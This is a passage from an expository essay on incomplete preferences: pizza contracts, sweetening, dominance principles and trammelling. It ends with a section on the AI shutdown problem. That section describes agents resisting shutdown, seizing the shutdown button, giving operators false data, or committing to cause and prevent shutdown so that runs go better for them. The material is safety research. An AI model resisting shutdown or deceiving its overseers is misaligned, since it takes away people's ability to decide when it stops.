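Accepting is better for each of them on average, but they refuse because one of them loses by it and objects, however the coin lands. They would both do better to sign a contract before the toss in which John agrees not to block anchovy and David agrees not to block pepperoni. The chance of anchovy would stay at one half, and the other half would go to pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom. Plan inertia would get them the same result without a contract, since a plan to accept both offers is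 better than a plan to refuse both.

### Why the contract may have to be random

The simple contract can fail if one offer is much more common than the other. Let p be the probability of heads. Accepting both offers changes David's average utility by 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, and John's by −p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 3p. Both gain only when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. At p = 0.2, David would lose 0.4 on average, because the two would usually be giving up anchovy for pepperoni.

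Wentworth and Lorell solve this by deciding at random, as soon as the contract is signed, who has to give way. At p = 0.2, John could agree to give way for certain and David with probability 1/4. The chance of anchovy is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.8, the same as before. The remaining 0.2 probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, so John and David each gain 0.2.

The same trick works in their original set-up, where the two start with cheese and get three random offers. If each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings, their chances of finishing with each one, out of 64, are:

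| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 |
| Both always give way | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 |
| John always gives way, David with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 |

If both always give way, John's average rises by 7/64 and David's by only 1/64. The random contract raises each man's average by 3/64 and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged.

Wentworth and Lorell argue more generally that any system with finitely many options that accepts only swaps it prefers can complete its preferences, at random if necessary, so that the only change is a shift of probability from less preferred options to more preferred ones. This shift is a strict improvement if the preferences are "strongly incomplete", meaning that the system prefers some B to some A but has no preference between either of them and some third option C. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni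 and C is anchovy, and the small-improvement test has the same pattern of preferences.

We complete such preferences by adding a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common and raising the second makes it less common, so some pair of probabilities leaves C exactly as common as before.

If an agent's preferences are not strongly incomplete, one utility function can represent them. Suppose the agent has no preference between x and y, or between y and z. Then it can't prefer x to z, because y would complete the forbidden pattern. So we can sort the options into groups with no preferences inside them, rank the groups, and give every option in a group the same number. Only an agent whose gaps survive some sweetening has anything to gain from a contract. (Whether signing one turns it into a maximizer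 of a single utility function is a further question, which the next section takes up.)

### Limits of the argument

Wentworth and Lorell offer the argument as a sketch and admit several problems with it. One is that David and John think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This makes sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets their preferences beforehand. But two people who can plan a contract can presumably also plan their trades. They might accept mushroom in place of a topping they like better because they expect to meet vegetarians who will swap sausage for it. The value of mushroom would then depend on how much time they had left and how many vegetarians they still expected to meet. A contract with a fixed ranking of toppings would go out of date, so they would need to agree on a policy that adapts.

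They may also disagree about the odds. Suppose David thinks the probability of heads is 0.2 and John thinks it is 0.8. Each expects to give way more often than the other. David will sign only if John gives way more than twice as often as David does, and John will sign only if the reverse is true, so no contract of this kind suits both. Wentworth and Lorell reply that people with different beliefs can also make bets or insure each other, which might make a deal possible.

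A single agent with a Bewley-style set of probabilities has a milder version of this problem. If p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, an agent with both utility functions can't rank accepting both offers against refusing, because accepting both lowers David's average at p = 0.3. But if she always accepts anchovy and accepts pepperoni with probability 0.8, the averages of both utility functions rise at every p in the range.

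### Two sealed envelopes

It's less clear that a gain on average should matter to someone who, however the coin lands, will only exchange one thing for another she can't rank against it. Philosophers call this problem opaque sweetening, from Hare's (2010) *Take the sugar*. Hare uses two opaque boxes and a dollar, but the would-be lawyer's jobs work just as well. She has to choose one of two sealed envelopes. A coin toss has put the law job in one and the philosophy job in the other, and whichever job is in the right-hand envelope comes with a small raise.

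| | Heads | Tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | A (3, 1) | B (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Right envelope | B+ (2, 4) | A+ (4, 2) | (3, 3) |

If she has an expected multi-utility representation with these two scores, she strictly prefers the right envelope. But if she opened both, she would find either A and B+ or B and A+, and she can't rank the two options in either pair. The pizza case has the same form, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A+, except that only one of the two options has a sweetened version.

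Hare describes the problem as a choice between two approaches for decision theorists and developed a theory for each. Under what Hare calls prospectism, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion of her preferences. Every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so she has to take the right envelope. Under Hare's other theory, deferentialism, she can use a different completion for each way the coin could land. She can favour law if it landed heads and philosophy if tails, so she may take the left envelope. Bales and colleagues note that Hare leans towards prospectism.

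### The case for the sweetened gamble

One of Hare's arguments is that the raise gives the agent a reason to take the right envelope, and she knows of no reason to take the left one. Bales and colleagues respond with a case in which similar reasoning goes wrong. You have lost everything in a fire, and a charity has tossed a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for casual clothes. The right box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher went in the left box and the charity added a suit to both boxes. You would much rather have casual clothes and a suit than any other combination, and only the left box can contain both. Yet the two boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and the right one has an extra dollar.

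The case shows that we can't count the good features of a gamble separately when their value depends on how they combine. It isn't an objection to averaging, which evaluates whole outcomes and can rank the left box higher.

Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents another of Hare's arguments, which goes as follows:

1. Imagine a third envelope, the twin of the right one, which contains A+ if the coin landed heads and B+ if it landed tails. It is better than the left envelope either way.
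2. The right envelope and its twin give her the same chances of the same jobs, so she should be indifferent between them.
3. So she should prefer the right envelope to the left one.

Bales and colleagues reject the idea that only the chances matter. They point out that she should take a free raise on a single sealed job whatever the odds, while prospectism requires her to take the right envelope only if the odds are close to even. For instance, if a die put A on the left with probability 5/6, the left envelope would average about (2.7, 1.3) and the right about (2.3, 3.7), so she couldn't rank them. But this doesn't seem to be a weakness, because with uneven odds the right envelope and its twin no longer offer the same chances, and we shouldn't expect the argument to apply.

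*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends the same conclusion from a more general principle. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for each possible outcome, it is at least as likely to give you something at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. For example, suppose a fair coin is flipped, and one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, while another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but you should still prefer it because it gives you equal chances of $4 and $2 rather than of $3 and $1. The right envelope stochastically dominates the left one in the same way.

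(The definition needs some care when preferences are incomplete. Lederman, following Jeffrey Sanford Russell, shows that it can count a gamble as dominant even if one of its outcomes is worse than everything the other gamble could give. Lederman's alternative is to divide both gambles into pieces and pair each piece of one with an equally likely piece of the other. The dominant gamble's outcome must be at least as good in every pair and strictly better in at least one. The right envelope passes this test too.)

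A sceptic might accept stochastic dominance for sums of money but not for jobs that she can't rank. Francis and Gustafsson therefore start from a weaker assumption. If one option is better than another in every way she cares about, she should be indifferent about which of two equally likely states gives her which option. They also assume transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets her ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Now take three equally likely states, and let "no job" be worse in every way than either career:

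| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Law | Philosophy | No job |
| G2 | No job | Philosophy | Law |
| G3 | Philosophy | No job | Law |
| G4 | Philosophy | Law | No job |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping "no job" with one of the careers, so she is indifferent between the two gambles. By transitivity, she is indifferent between G1 and G4, which differ only in whether she gets law in state 1 and philosophy in state 2 or the reverse. So she should also be indifferent about which way the coin assigns the two careers, and the twin argument depends on this indifference.

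Each step here is hard to reject. Some theorists reject the sure-thing principle because of Maurice Allais's examples, but those examples depend on the special appeal of a guaranteed gain, and none of these four gambles has a certain outcome.

### The case for judging by outcomes

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, uses a case about charity to argue that you may take the left envelope. You want to give cash to either a meals programme or an arts programme, and neither gift would be better than the other, even if one were slightly improved. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. You then notice a traveller with a heavy suitcase who is walking east and would be glad of a lift. Going east now has a higher expected value than going west under every value function in the set. But you know that going east won't have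 a better outcome than going west would have had, so Schoenfield concludes that you may go either way.

Schoenfield argues that we care about expected value only because we care about value. If you know that spinach is no healthier for you than kale, a doctor who insists on spinach is no longer just looking after your health. In the same way, Schoenfield thinks that a theory that requires you to go east has an "expected-value fetish". Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle, Competitiveness, under which an action is permissible if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative.

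Many people feel that you should obviously help the traveller. Schoenfield suggests that they feel this way because we are rarely certain that neither programme is better and that the two aren't exactly equal. If there is any chance that they are equal, the lift could make the difference. On this view, the permission to go west applies only to someone who knows that the two outcomes can't be ranked, which limits it considerably in practice.

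Hare considered a related argument, that you may defer to what you would think if you knew all the facts. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this can't be right in general. Suppose the lawyer will get the law job either way, and can choose between a raise if a coin lands heads and the same raise if it lands tails. She should be indifferent between the two arrangements now, even though she knows she won't be once the coin has landed.

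They also think that someone who cares only about outcomes should take the right envelope. The lawyer cares about how comfortable and interesting her job is, and the right envelope does better on average in both respects. A defender of Competitiveness could object that this assumes what is in dispute, since it lets a gain in comfort when the coin lands one way make up for a loss when it lands the other.

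Lederman has an objection that doesn't depend on averaging across different goods. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks, values each in proportion to its number, and is neutral about risk. She can't rank many trades of one for the other. She has two gambles to choose from:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matchsticks only | Lose 4 matchsticks | Win 4 matchsticks |
| Marbles only | Lose 2 marbles | Win 4 marbles |

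The matchstick gamble is worth nothing to Mira on average and the marble gamble is worth one marble, so she should clearly choose the marbles. But if she can't rank the two outcomes on heads, or the two on tails, Competitiveness lets her choose the matchsticks. Deferentialism has even stranger results. Lederman shows that it would let her turn down a coin toss that wins her a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses her one on tails, as long as she cares a lot about matchsticks if the coin lands tails and hardly at all if it lands heads.

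### When no prize is better

Someone can take the right envelope without accepting everything that follows from expected multi-utility. Lederman offers Mira another coin toss, the Hard Game. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She can't rank either result against what she has, but on average she gains one matchstick and one marble.

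Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance forbids a preference for the game. It allows you to prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The principle is weaker than Competitiveness because the two outcomes can come from different states. It therefore allows the lawyer to prefer the right envelope, since A+ is better than A. In the pizza case, it allows David and John to prefer accepting both offers, since pepperoni is better than mushroom.

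But Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, the axiom behind the expected multi-utility theorem. If we write Mira's gains as (matchsticks, marbles), the argument runs as follows:

1. She is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same is true for four marbles.
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die that gives her (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
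3. Improve two of these results, from (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and from (0, −4) to (4, −4). She now prefers the die to what she has.
4. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is worth (−2, 4) to her, because only the matchsticks vary. Likewise, an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is worth (4, −2).
5. By independence, the improved die is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she prefers the Hard Game to what she has.

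Lederman thinks this preference would be bizarre. Mira doesn't enjoy coin tosses for their own sake, and she has no preference among the two prizes and what she already has. Lederman also proves that we can keep both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance if we give up independence. However, the resulting theory is less developed than expected multi-utility, and Lederman doesn't fully endorse it.

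Francis and Gustafsson reply with an example in which you can take a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between one with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. If you value both money and holidays linearly, you will presumably prefer the definite offer, because the toss averages only $150,000 and 30 days. Yet you might not prefer the definite offer to either of the other jobs on its own. These preferences seem natural, and they violate Negative Dominance. The example is persuasive, perhaps because it's easy to see what you would be giving up on average. Mira's preference for the Hard Game looks less bizarre when we describe it the same way.

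### What the inertial agent loses

An agent who refuses a trade keeps what she has, so the no-loss proof still holds in all these cases. The dispute is about whether she has missed something better.

If stochastic dominance is right, she has lost something by refusing. Before the toss, an agent with David's and John's utilities strictly prefers accepting both offers to refusing both, but applying inertia to each trade separately leads her to refuse both. The loss is unusual, though, because once the coin has landed, there is no topping she could have had and would have preferred.

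It also makes her behaviour depend oddly on what she knows. Suppose the lawyer already holds the left envelope and can swap it for the right one. With both envelopes sealed, she strictly prefers the right one, so the inertia rule lets her swap. If she opens them first, she finds two jobs that she can't rank, so she keeps the left one. She would therefore pay not to look, even though looking is free and she could ignore what she saw.

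If Competitiveness is right, she has lost nothing by refusing, because she never ends up with something worse than the alternative. But she was also free to accept, and neither side in the dispute thinks that accepting both offers is a mistake.

It also matters whether we are talking about two people or one. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, use a principle on which one gamble is better than another if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones. The pizza contract meets this condition. David has the same chance of 3 as before and gets 2 instead of 1 the rest of the time, while John has the same chance of 1 and gets 3 instead of 2. It would be hard to tell either of them that the contract does them no good. (Tarsney and colleagues combine this principle with Negative Dominance to argue against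 many forms of incompleteness in what is good for people.)

When a single agent has two utility functions, there are no separate people, like David and John, to benefit from the trade. Lederman remarks that it's much less appealing to give weight to the prospects of abstract dimensions of value than to those of people. The argument for accepting the trade must then rest on stochastic dominance or independence, and picturing the utility functions as members of a committee doesn't strengthen it.

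Refusal is harder to defend on either view when the offer is repeated. Suppose the coin decides the offer afresh each day, and what matters is the total utility over all the pizzas. After two days, there is an even chance that the coin has landed once each way. In that case, refusing both times gives the agent a total of (4, 3), which is strictly worse than the (5, 4) she would have got by accepting. If the coin lands the same way both times, she can't rank the two totals. After a hundred days, accepting is better on both utility functions if the number of heads is between 34 and 66, which has a probability of about 99.9%. The policy of refusing every offer can then no longer be defended as competitive, because it is almost certain to turn out worse.

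## Whether the agent maximizes a single utility function after all

The contract that David and John sign fills the gap in their joint preferences. Once each has agreed to give way, they will make every swap that moves up the list of cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni and sausage, and refuse every swap that moves down it, so a single utility function describes them. Under some conditions, a single utility function also describes how any agent that avoids missed gains behaves in any one decision problem. But the same function need not describe the agent's behavior across different problems, so incomplete preferences can be more than a roundabout description of an ordinary maximizer.

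### Three trades that no single function fits

Consider three things the would-be lawyer does under trade-by-trade inertia. When she has A, she refuses B. When she has B, she refuses A+. When she has A, she accepts A+, and she would pay a few dollars for the swap. If she were maximizing a utility function u over the four jobs, we would have

u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(A+) > u(A),

which is impossible. The few dollars matter because otherwise we could say that all three jobs had the same utility and that she broke the ties as she pleased. Plan inertia leads to the same three choices if each offer is a separate problem with nothing to follow.

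Changing jobs is a nuisance, so perhaps she has an ordinary utility function and a fixed switching cost, k, and accepts an offer only if it raises her utility by more than k. This can explain the three choices. For example, let k be 1 and let A, B and A+ have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1.5. But it can't explain what she does with all four jobs. She accepts the swaps from A− to A and from A to A+, so

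u(A) − u(A−) > k and u(A+) − u(A) > k.

Adding these gives u(A+) − u(A−) > 2k. She also refuses to swap A− for B, or B for A+, so

u(B) − u(A−) ≤ k and u(A+) − u(B) ≤ k.

Adding these gives u(A+) − u(A−) ≤ 2k, which is a contradiction.

The switching cost could instead depend on the swap. If moving between law jobs costs nothing and changing career costs a lot, a single utility function does fit her trades. But someone who has no job isn't changing career, so the cost can't affect her choice between B and A+. Under this explanation, she must prefer one of them or be exactly indifferent, and if she is indifferent, a small raise in either job would make her prefer that job. We can therefore tell a switching cost from a gap in her preferences by running the small-improvement test on someone who has neither option yet.

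The argument doesn't depend on inertia. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen considers an agent that chooses freely among undominated options. From a menu of A, A+ and B, it might take A+ or B, which we could explain by indifference between the two. But from a menu of A+, B and B+, an agent indifferent between A+ and B would be certain to take B+, whereas this agent might still take A+. The incomplete ranking predicts the agent's behaviour on both menus, while the complete ranking that explains its choices from the first menu doesn't predict its behaviour on the second.

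A utility function over whole histories can fit all of this. It assigns 1 to every sequence of offers and responses in which the lawyer follows the inertia rule and 0 to every other sequence, so she maximizes utility whatever the offers are. But we could construct the same kind of function for the professor who pays $60 to end up with the original contract. Since such a function can fit any behaviour, we can't use its existence to predict what an agent will do next.

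*Why Subagents?* also distinguishes states by their history, but does so to make preferences consistent. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two separate states. The traveller can never swap one for the other, so Wentworth concludes that there is no preference between them. Dividing states by history therefore creates new gaps in the preferences instead of removing the old ones.

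### One function for each problem

Now suppose the agent faces a single decision problem and knows all the offers in advance. She has finitely many plans and utility functions, and she can randomize among the plans. Then every undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum of her utility functions, with a positive weight on each. Evren attributes a result of this kind to Aumann's 1962 and 1964 papers.

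The proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem again. Each plan becomes a list of its expected scores, one for each utility function. Let y be the undominated plan and x₁, …, xₘ the others.

1. By randomizing, the agent can move from y towards any of the other plans or any mixture of them. Collect the differences xᵢ − y, along with all their sums with non-negative weights. These directions form a convex cone, and the cone is closed because there are finitely many plans.
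2. Apart from zero, no direction in the cone raises some scores without lowering any. If one did, she could move a short way in that direction, and the result would dominate y.
3. So the cone doesn't meet the set of lists whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. There is therefore a flat surface through the origin with the cone on one side, or touching it, and this set strictly on the other.
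4. The surface gives us a weight for each score. All the weights are positive, because the set in step 3 contains (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on. The weighted sum of any direction in the cone is at most zero, so no plan has a higher weighted sum than y.

The result can fail if she can't randomize, as it did for the prize that scored (0.4, 0.4). It can also fail if she has infinitely many plans. Suppose the available scores fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The plan that scores (1, 0) is undominated, but it has the highest weighted sum only if the second score has zero weight.

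For the lawyer, let w be the weight on the first score and 1 − w the weight on the second. Then A is worth 1 + 2w, A+ is worth 2 + 2w and B is worth 3 − 2w. We can work out which weights would explain what she does under plan inertia:

| Problem | What she does | Weight on the first score |
|---|---|---|
| She has A and can swap it for B | She keeps A | At least 1/2 |
| She has B and can swap it for A+ | She keeps B | At most 1/4 |
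| She has A and can swap it for B, then B for A+ | She ends up with A+ | At least 1/4 |

Each choice maximizes a weighted sum, but no single weight explains both of the first two. The weights that fit a plan depend on which other plans are available. Under plan inertia, her starting point also helps determine which undominated plan she chooses.

The same thing happens with probabilities. If our agent from Bewley's theorem owns the bet on E, she won't sell it for $55, as if the probability of E were at least 0.55. If she doesn't own it, she won't buy it for $35, as if the probability were at most 0.35.

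The theorem also helps to explain why David and John gain from a contract. Let their weights add up to 1. Swapping mushroom for anchovy raises the weighted sum if David's weight is above 1/3, and swapping anchovy for pepperoni raises it if his weight is below 2/3. Refusing both swaps would maximize the sum only if his weight were both at most 1/3 and at least 2/3. That is impossible, so some other plan must be better for one of them and no worse for the other. With a 0.2 probability of heads, the random contract maximizes the sum when David's weight is exactly 2/3. At that weight, David's loss from the second swap cancels John's gain, so the contract can leave that swap to chance without changing the sum.

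If an agent treated its whole life as one decision problem and chose an undominated plan at the start, it could act from then on like a maximizer of a single weighted sum. This is the best argument that it was an ordinary maximizer all along. But we can only work out the weights from the plan it chose. We might have needed different weights if it had started with something else or expected other offers, whereas an ordinary maximizer uses the same utility function in every problem.

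### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth interprets the set of functions as a committee in which every member can veto a change. The alternative is a single "weak" utility function, much like Aumann's one-way utility, that respects the agent's preferences and fills the gaps arbitrarily. Wentworth objects that this treats the missing preference between pepperoni and mushroom as one we haven't discovered yet. Some systems have no such preference and tend to keep whichever topping they have.

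One of Wentworth's main examples is a financial market in which each trader accepts a deal only if it doesn't make that trader worse off. The market's overall portfolio depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders as well as on prices, so in general no single utility function describes the market. (Economists say that the market has no representative agent.) The traders will never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between two distributions of it. Wentworth also hypothesizes that a committee of this kind may describe human behaviour better than a single utility function does.

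The committee is a more natural model of a market, which really does have members, than of a single agent. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen points out that building an agent out of subagents isn't the same as building one agent whose preferences have gaps. The size of the committee is also partly a matter of convention. If someone prefers A+ to A and can't rank B against either, there are five ways to complete the ranking, since B can go above A+, level with A+, between the two, level with A or below A. Under one representation theorem that Petersen uses, the committee includes all five. Wentworth needs only two, one with B at the top and one with B at the bottom.

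Evren suggests that how to interpret the agent depends on the representation. In Dubra and colleagues' version, the agent resembles a coalition of people who follow the Pareto rule, which favours a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. In Evren's version, where every function is a one-way utility, each function is more like a possible "self", because someone who maximized it would always choose an undominated option.

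Our weighted sums are selves in this sense, so a committee that settled on a whole plan at the start could make its decisions by maximizing one of them. This would not work for a committee that voted on each offer separately, because no single function fits its votes.

### Is a policy for choosing across gaps a preference?

One can also object that the repairs in effect fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose that an agent swaps A for B and from then on always refuses A−. We could then say that it prefers B to A−. It may still have an incomplete ranking internally, along with a memory of what it has turned down, but it behaves like an agent with a settled preference.

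The objection is hard to reject if preference is just reliable choice. Thornley (2025) uses a similar definition in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, where an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

In a reply to Wentworth's *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), Thornley concedes that agents who stick to their plans act as if they had completed their preferences when they face a money pump. But this "as if" preference may lack other features of a real one. Someone who prefers B to A− and faces a lottery between them will normally pay a little to improve the chance of B. Under her policy, the lawyer won't pay even a dollar for this if she hasn't turned down anything better, because paying would raise her second score on average but lower her first.

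This difference disappears if the lottery comes after she has turned something down. Suppose she gives up A and then has to choose between two lotteries. One gives her a 90% chance of A− and a 10% chance of B, and the other reverses these odds. The first lottery averages (1.9, 0.3), which is worse than A on both scores. The second averages (1.1, 2.7), which is not. If she follows the policy of never choosing anything worse than what she has turned down, she must take the second lottery. She therefore shifts probability from A− to B, just as she would if she preferred B.

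So within a single problem, the policy can be indistinguishable from a preference. Unlike a preference, though, it need not carry over to other problems. As we saw, the lawyer may accept A− if she starts afresh with B next year, and so may a friend who had B all along. It would be misleading to say that she prefers B to A− if she chooses B over A− only after refusing A.

This answer assumes that she starts afresh. If she instead remembers everything she has turned down and applies the policy for the rest of her life, one refusal of A rules out A− for good. Each refusal may close more gaps, so over time she will look more like someone with complete preferences. But some gaps will stay open, because the policy rules out an option only if it is worse than something she has refused, and so it never rules out an undominated one. However many of these offers she has seen, she may still choose either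 A+ or B.

### How far repeated choice closes the gaps

Petersen calls this kind of gap-closing "trammelling". It occurs when repeated choices reduce the set of options that an agent may permissibly choose, even though its underlying preferences stay the same. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines how far it can go for an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's rule for choosing among undominated plans. The answer depends on what the agent knows about the offers to come:

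| What the agent knows | Does trammelling occur? |
|---|---|
| It knows all the offers, or can assign probabilities to them | No |
| It doesn't foresee some later choices, but they add no new options | No |
| It doesn't foresee some later choices, and they add new options | Sometimes, within a limit |

Petersen's argument for the first case is conceptual. A hungry and thirsty mule stands five metres from a bale of hay and five metres from a bucket of water, in different directions, and can't rank one against the other. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it now prefers hay, since it was free to go either way when it set out. Similarly, an agent that carries out a plan is only doing what it was already free to do.

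For the second case, Petersen proves that the agent's choices remain as arbitrary as before. The third case is different. Suppose the lawyer thinks she is making a final choice between A and B, and takes B. Someone then unexpectedly offers her A−. If she doesn't want to end up with something worse than a job she knowingly gave up, she has to refuse. She then acts as if she preferred B to A−, even though her preferences don't rank the two.

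The limit in the third case comes from two theorems, which assume transitive preferences and no chance events. Under the first, the agent can still choose arbitrarily from a menu if it can't rank any of the menu's options against each other and prefers nothing else to any of them. The second theorem also assumes that comparability is transitive, so if the agent can compare x with y, and y with z, it can compare x with z. The options then fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. Petersen proves that the agent's choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. The lawyer's four jobs form two classes, law and philosophy, and the choice between A+ and B stays arbitrary.

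The second theorem doesn't apply to the lawyer if her salary can vary, because comparability is then not transitive. She can compare A with a law job that pays $2,000 more, and that job with B, but she can't compare A with B. If she adds the better-paid law job to the four on her list, it beats all of them, so there is no longer a choice between careers to preserve.

Wentworth replied that Petersen's approach only "frontloads" the trammelling, because the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He argued that these preferences are complete even if we don't know beforehand which ones they will be. Petersen answered that picking a plan doesn't reveal a complete ranking even at the start, since an agent that takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B might take A+ if it faced the same menu again.

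The weighted-sum theorem suggests that both of them are partly right. Once the agent has settled on a plan, a single utility function may describe everything it goes on to do, as Wentworth says. But that function may not describe what the agent would do in a different problem, or in the same problem a second time. Which of these matters more depends on what we want to know. If the agent is about to carry out a plan that harms us, the first matters more, because the plan is just as harmful even if the agent could have chosen another.

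### Why AI researchers want gaps that last

Petersen and Wentworth were discussing a proposal for making artificial agents that people can switch off. Thornley defines the task in *The Shutdown Problem* as creating agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

Complete preferences make this difficult. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short run that ends in shutdown and a longer one. If we improve the longer run slightly, the agent will prefer it and may resist shutdown, and if we improve the short run instead, the agent may try to cause shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. This is like the small-improvement test, but here no improvement, however large, creates a preference between runs of different lengths.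 Petersen's second theorem suits these agents better than it suits the lawyer. If an agent can compare all runs of the same length, each length forms its own class.

Thornley doesn't use the inertia rule, partly because some menus have no obvious status quo. Instead, training gives the agent a lower reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so it learns to choose between lengths at random. To avoid money pumps, the agent makes a plan and sticks to it. Gustafsson would call this irrational, but Thornley replies that the irrationality hardly matters as long as we can train agents to behave this way.

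In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth worries that a capable agent would fill the gaps in its preferences with a version of the pizza contract. It could commit to causing shutdown in some situations and preventing it in others, so that the overall chance of shutdown stayed the same but the runs without shutdown went better. The agent would prefer this, but it would be a failure for the people in charge, because they want to decide *when* the agent shuts down.

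Thornley's answer is that resisting shutdown usually costs something, which gives the agent a strict preference against it. Filling gaps can create new strict preferences, but can't reverse existing ones. To illustrate, suppose that an agent cares only about making paperclips and has two options:

| | If the run is short | If the run is long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
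| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because resisting gives it more paperclips on average. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at each length, so it allows shutdown.

This works only if the agent must give something up to resist. A reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that an agent might have spare time in which to seize the button, or might find it easier to give its operators false data than to collect real data. In such cases the agent could resist without giving anything up, so it would have no strict preference against resisting.

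According to Thornley, these agents will have complete preferences once people put them to use. A competent agent treats every length as possible whatever it does, so all its real choices are between lotteries that include the same possible lengths. It has gaps only between lotteries that differ in which lengths are possible, so it never faces a choice where it has a gap. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, it will maximize expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each length. An agent trained to have permanent gaps could therefore end up maximizing a single function, but it would act as if it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

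The evidence that such training works comes from simple agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where they could press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose nearly at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either. This shows that training can create the right pattern of choices, but the experiment didn't test whether the pattern would survive in an agent capable of working out Wentworth's contract.

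Thorstad's main objection to these agents is that they give up a lot for safety. They choose at random between the short game and the long one, no matter how many more coins the long one contains. Thorstad compares them to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley had already discussed a similar comparison. The tax-dodger reasons badly because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. Thornley's agent has no preference between a long game and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But this doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because the people who use the agent may well prefer the long game.

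*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* offers a solution to the shutdown problem that doesn't rely on the agent having gaps in its preferences. It gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so no gain on a task, however large, can justify ignoring the instruction. The utility functions are ranked, as in Hausner and Wendel's theorem, and the agent considers its task only when the instruction doesn't settle what to do. The incomplete preferences in the title belong to people. Someone forced to choose between two options she can't rank may choose differently the next time, and a machine learning her preferences from her choices will wrongly classify this as irrational.
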